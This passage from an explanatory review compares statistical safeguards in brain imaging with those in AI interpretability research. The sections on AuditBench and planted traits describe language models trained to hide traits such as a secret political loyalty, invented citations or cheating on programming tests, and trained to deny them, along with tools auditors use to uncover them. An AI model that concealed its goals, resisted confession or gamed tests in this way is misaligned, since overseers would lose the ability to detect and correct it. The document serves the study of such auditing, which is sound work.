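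The reply is convincing for some purposes. Someone who wants to remove a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject can test directly whether the removal works and leaves other knowledge intact, so it doesn't matter whether another seed would have produced different latents. Ghosh and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens came close to the version trained on 500 million at reconstructing activations and at detecting a given concept with one latent. The concept test is weaker evidence of usefulness, though, because an autoencoder with a random decoder also came close to a fully trained one on a similar test.

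Researchers who take the pragmatic view give up some of the claims that made autoencoders attractive. They can no longer count a model's concepts by counting latents, or conclude that a model has no representation of something because one dictionary lacks a latent for it. This matters for safety audits, because an auditor who finds no latent that responds to deception in one dictionary might find one in a dictionary trained from another seed.

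## Which safeguards have been shown to work

An auditor who worries that one dictionary has missed a latent for deception can train several more from different seeds. Even a sensible precaution like this can fail, or catch one error and miss another. Three kinds of evidence can support a safeguard. A mathematical proof can guarantee a limit on errors if its assumptions hold. Researchers can also test the safeguard on a problem whose answer they already know, or check whether published results changed after people adopted it.

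A safeguard may be backed by theory, by tests on real data, or by wide use, and having one doesn't guarantee the others. The standard cluster tests in fMRI had a mathematical theory behind them but often failed on resting scans. Permutation tests for comparing two groups have a proof and did well on the same scans, but they don't help readers if few researchers use them.

### How many fMRI papers correct for multiple tests

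*An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018) examined 388 papers from 2017 and summarised three earlier surveys.

| Year of the papers | Number of papers | No formal correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2012 | 241 | 41% |
| 2010–2011, six leading journals | 100 | 19% |
| 2010–2011, seven leading journals | 814 | 6% |
| 2017 | 388 | 4.4% |

The two surveys of leading journals cover the same years but found very different rates, so the rate depends heavily on which papers are chosen. The fairest comparison is between 41% and 4.4%, because neither of those surveys was limited to leading journals. A drop that large probably reflects a real change in practice.

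The quality of the corrections improved less. Of the 270 papers from 2017 that used cluster tests, 53% used a cluster-defining threshold more lenient than 0.001 or didn't report one, compared with about 61% in an earlier survey. Among FSL users, only 23% met the 0.001 standard, up from 20%. Eight papers used permutation to test voxels or clusters. Yeung collected the papers in July 2017, a year after *Cluster failure* came out, so many of these researchers had probably finished their analyses before it was published.

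These surveys measure what researchers do, not whether their results became more accurate. Yeung also left out resting-state and connectivity studies, so the figures don't cover how often researchers correct for the tens of thousands of links in a brain network.

### Trade-offs in correcting for movement

Researchers can only partially test a correction for movement because they don't know a brain's true connectivity. After a good correction, the amount people moved should hardly predict their measured connectivity. Rastko Ciric and colleagues (2017) used this test to compare 14 methods on scans of 393 young people, and Linden Parkes and colleagues (2018) compared 19 on several datasets.

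No method was best in every respect. Global signal regression weakened the overall relationship between movement and connectivity, but made the remaining relationship depend more on the distance between regions. Scrubbing reduced both problems but discarded data, and Parkes and colleagues found that much of its benefit came from excluding the people who moved most. An ICA-based cleaning program was somewhat less effective than scrubbing but discarded less data. The differences found between people with schizophrenia and healthy people also depended heavily on the method.

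Movement correction has also changed findings, and few other safeguards in brain imaging have such direct evidence behind them. Most of the developmental pattern that Petersen's group had reported disappeared on reanalysis. In the large study of American children, scrubbing left almost no exaggerated effects.

### Preregistration and registered reports

In preregistration, researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the data. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. Both are meant to prevent selective reporting. Yeung notes that one journal's 2016 guidelines recommended preregistration for imaging studies. However, the best-known evidence that preregistration changes results comes from medicine and psychology.

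Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large American trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials in advance. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, but only 44% of registered reports did.

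Less selective reporting would produce these large differences, but it may not be the only cause. Medical treatment improved over the decades, which made further benefits harder to show, and many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies whose results may have been in doubt. Neither comparison covers brain imaging or language models. Preregistration also does nothing to prevent circular analysis, or disagreement between reasonable analyses like those of the 70 teams.

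### Networks with known circuits

To test a method for finding circuits, researchers need a network whose circuit they already know. A program called Tracr translates simple algorithms directly into transformer weights, but most of those weights are zero, unlike those of a trained model. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trained more realistic networks to carry out the same algorithms. During training, the researchers patched activations from one input into a run on another. They penalised the network if patching a component of the intended circuit didn't have the effect the algorithm predicted, or if patching any other component changed the output.

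Researchers tried five discovery methods on 16 of the collection's 86 small networks. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, did significantly better than three of the other methods. It was statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG, a faster method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients. Earlier tests on circuits that people had found by hand had not clearly separated ACDC from one of the three methods it beat here, so testing on networks with known answers was more informative.

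Gupta and colleagues regard their networks as an easy test and reason that a method that fails on them won't work on a large model. This standard may be too strict, because the training left these networks with very small gradients, which may handicap gradient-based methods in a way that an ordinary model would not.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on both a network with a known circuit and ordinary language models. For the known circuit, the score is the chance that a method ranks a true connection above a false one. GPT-2's true circuit is unknown, so its score measures how far circuits of various sizes depart from the full model's behaviour, and zero is best. Both columns below are for the task of completing a sentence with the right name.

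| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Distance from GPT-2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of connections | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Gradient estimate, activations replaced by averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, one version | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Exact patching had the best faithfulness score on GPT-2, but on the known circuit it did worse than random choice. This shows that a method's faithfulness on one network is a poor guide to whether it will find the true circuit in another. It doesn't prove that faithful circuits are wrong, because the networks differ and exact patching is so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples. Mueller and colleagues also point out that exact patching tests each connection separately, so it can miss connections that matter only in combination.

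Their benchmark includes a test of sparse autoencoders, in which a method has to find the part of a model that holds a specific variable, such as the position of the right answer among four options. On easy science questions, patching selected neurons in Gemma-2-2B changed the answer as predicted 63% of the time, averaged over layers, while patching selected autoencoder latents did so 54% of the time. This result gives no reason to prefer latents to neurons, though the test has no planted answer, because the algorithm that supplies the predictions is a hypothesis about the model.

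Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set, so that people who submit methods can't tune them on the final questions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects were particularly effective ways of finding circuits in a competition based on the benchmark. This is some evidence that checking stability improves a circuit, as well as revealing how uncertain it is. But the competition scored circuits by faithfulness, not by comparison with a known answer.

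### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A researcher who has found a circuit in an ordinary model can't compare it with the true one, but can test whether it has the properties a true circuit should have. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random input, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better than the other. With the researchers' settings, a circuit fails if there is significant evidence that it wins less than 40% or more than 60% of the time.
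- **Independence.** With the circuit disabled, the rest of the model should know nothing about the task. The circuit fails if the scores of the remaining network are still related to those of the full model.
- **Minimality.** Every connection should matter. The researchers add random, presumably useless, paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing a connection from them. The circuit fails if removing one of its own connections has no more effect than that, after a Bonferroni correction for the number of connections.

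They applied the tests to two circuits built with Tracr and four that other researchers had found in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built with Tracr | Both pass | Both pass | Both pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Completing the documentation of computer code | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Completing a sentence with the right name | Fails | Fails | Fails |
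| Continuing with a later year | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The built circuits passed, as they should, so the tests don't reject every circuit. The circuits for names and years, both from GPT-2, are among the most studied, and they failed all three tests. About half the connections in the year circuit and about a fifth of those in the name circuit could be removed without making the circuit less faithful.

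Shi and colleagues also devised gentler tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The name and year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. This shows that the two circuits aren't arbitrary, though a random circuit may do badly because it lacks one essential connection. Disabling either circuit by replacing its activations with those from an altered prompt did more damage than disabling the entire model in the same way. The researchers concluded that measuring such damage is not enough to evaluate a circuit.

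In the equivalence and independence tests, a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. A circuit passes if the data don't show that it is flawed, so a flawed circuit may pass if the researcher uses too few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

Two later works discuss the tests without running them on new circuits. Mueller and colleagues cite the tests but use their own scores, because they want to compare discovery methods rather than individual circuits. They include random circuits as a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the tests the closest existing version of what it recommends, and extends the idea to probes.

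### Models trained to hide a trait

Researchers can also plant an answer by training a model to have a hidden trait and asking someone else to find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 traits, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations. They taught each model its trait through either example conversations or documents that describe the model as having it. They then used either a milder or a stronger method to train each model not to confess.

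The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and, in most runs, use one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Many varied openings for the target's answer | 51.6% |
| Many imagined messages from users, written by the target | 53.2% |
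| Many passages of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools don't look inside the target model. Each uses another language model to write a varied set of prompts for the target. Without those prompts, the same techniques did no better than chatting with it.

Tools that read or change activations had mixed results. On models that had learned their trait from documents and had the milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by more than three percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped in individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer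 questions about another model's activations.

The gains may be somewhat inflated because Sheshadri and colleagues used 12 of the 56 models to develop their tools and included those 12 in the overall results. The model that opposed regulation was one of those 12. This is a mild form of the circularity that arises when researchers use the test questions to choose steering settings.

Investigators sometimes failed even when they had useful information. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. The scoring also has no penalty for wrong guesses, even nine of them, so the success rate doesn't measure how often an investigator would report a hidden trait in a model that has none.

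### Planted traits and natural behaviour

A tool's success can depend on how researchers planted the trait it is tested on. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) trained models to have the same traits in different ways and tried four techniques that use a model's internals. Success usually differed substantially between the easiest and hardest versions, and overall it was lower than earlier work suggested. *How to train your model organism* (2026) audited 163 models with planted biases in a clinical setting. All three tools that used internals helped investigators find racial bias, but one of them, steering, made investigators less likely to find age bias.

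Behaviour that nobody planted may be harder still. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in models' answers to real users, then edited the prompts to find its cause. For example, in 26 of 30 answers, Gemma-3-27B misread what a short function did. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model misread it in only one of 30.

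The researchers then gave another language model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. They had already made the edit, so they knew the answer. None of sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders (which describe an activation in words) improved on predictions made from the conversation alone. The result was the same for two target models and three families of predictor.

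Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason for the contrast with planted traits. Narrow training often leaves a concept active that is unrelated to the prompt, so an investigator can look for the concept that doesn't fit. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt. The tools' output often included both the cause and the behaviour, but the output of natural language autoencoders explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that worked.

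This negative result is serious but limited. The predictor could only read activations, because letting it patch them would have come close to running the experiment. A tool might also help with causes that no edit to the prompt can reveal, which is where researchers most need one.

The tools are still changing. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used auditing tasks to develop versions of these autoencoders that make fewer false claims and perform better. They also found that longer training could reduce performance on some of the tasks. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to bring out a hidden behaviour by retraining a limited number of the model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples. The method worked in controlled settings without the auditor knowing what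 triggers the behaviour, but nobody has yet compared it with other auditing methods.

### Reporting steps, and who should follow them

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a routine for reporting any claim about a model's internals:

1. State which behaviour and inputs the claim covers, what form an explanation may take, what it should predict, and how to measure its errors.
2. Report how large those errors are for the best explanation found.
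3. Work out whether the evidence singles out one explanation. If several fit, report all of them.
4. Report the uncertainty, for example by resampling the data or changing the seed and settings.
5. Compare the result with a suitable null model.
6. Say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open.

Many of these safeguards take little compute when the method being tested is applied to an already trained model. Shuffling labels, randomly rotating a layer's activations or resetting one block of weights doesn't require retraining the language model, and resampling can reuse stored activations. At the usual threshold, the comparison with null models also keeps the chance of a false positive to at most 5%, however few random models the researcher uses. The paper's further claim that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain after full randomisation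 is too strong, because up to one in 20 would still pass.

Other parts take a lot of computation. Comparing a sparse autoencoder with autoencoders for 20 random networks requires training 20 more autoencoders. Finding every explanation that fits is even harder. Researchers have done it only for tiny networks, and the paper leaves the question of when a single explanation can be identified to future research.

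A common objection is that exploratory work should be exempt, because someone browsing latents for ideas would get little done if every hunch needed a null model and a confidence interval. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts work that generates hypotheses instead of testing them. This is reasonable as long as the researcher says which kind of work it is and somebody later tests the idea. The distinction can blur, as it did when researchers defended the "voodoo correlations" as merely descriptive.

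Researchers can also test whether a tool is good at suggesting ideas. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had pointed to the cause of a model's behaviour, such as answering an English prompt in Russian. In each case, a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier, but a tool for exploration should at least do better than guesses based only on behaviour.

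### Signs of adoption in 2026

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which the International Conference on Machine Learning lists among its papers for 2026, recommends the kind of safeguards that several studies from the same year used. For example, Korznikov and colleagues used random baselines, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their training runs, and Aswal and colleagues used a control model. Karvonen and colleagues reported results both with and without their quality filters.

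Practice is uneven, however. *ScopeSAE*, which uses circular scoring, and *AuditBench*, which reuses development models, also date from 2026. A handful of papers can't establish how common good or bad practice is. That would take a survey like Yeung's, and a further study would have to test whether papers with these safeguards hold up better than papers without them. For now, the case for the full reporting routine rests on argument, although some of its parts have stronger support.

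| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting for multiple tests | Chance results in a large search | Proof; voxel tests met the standard on resting scans; most fMRI papers now do it | Inaccurate p-values, confounders |
| Permuting whole people or documents | Correlated measurements | Proof, if the units are interchangeable; about 5% error on resting scans for two groups | Confounders that differ between groups |
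| Separate data for choosing and testing | Circular analysis | Proof, if the two sets are independent; one reanalysis cut a correlation from 0.81 to 0.56 | Flaws that both sets share |
| Scrubbing and other movement corrections | Head movement | Benchmarks with a partial answer; changed findings on reanalysis | Lost data, hidden effects, biased samples |
| Preregistration and registered reports | Selective reporting | Fewer positive results in medicine and psychology | Whether the planned analysis is sound |
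| Comparison with a null model | Results that any input would give | Proof for the chosen null model; changed conclusions about probes | Whether the null model is the right one; whether the model uses the information |
| Trying discovery methods on known circuits | Methods that find the wrong circuit | Known answers in small networks | Large models with many tasks |
| Shi and colleagues' tests | Incomplete or padded circuits | Both built circuits passed; well-known circuits failed | How often a bad circuit passes |
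| Trying tools on planted traits | Tools that don't help investigators | Known answers, with mixed results for tools that use activations | Natural behaviour, false alarms |
| Repeating with new seeds, prompts and settings | Unstable results | Removing unstable components improved circuit scores | Artefacts that are themselves stable |
| The full reporting routine | Vague or overstated claims | Recommended only | Whether it makes published claims more reliable |
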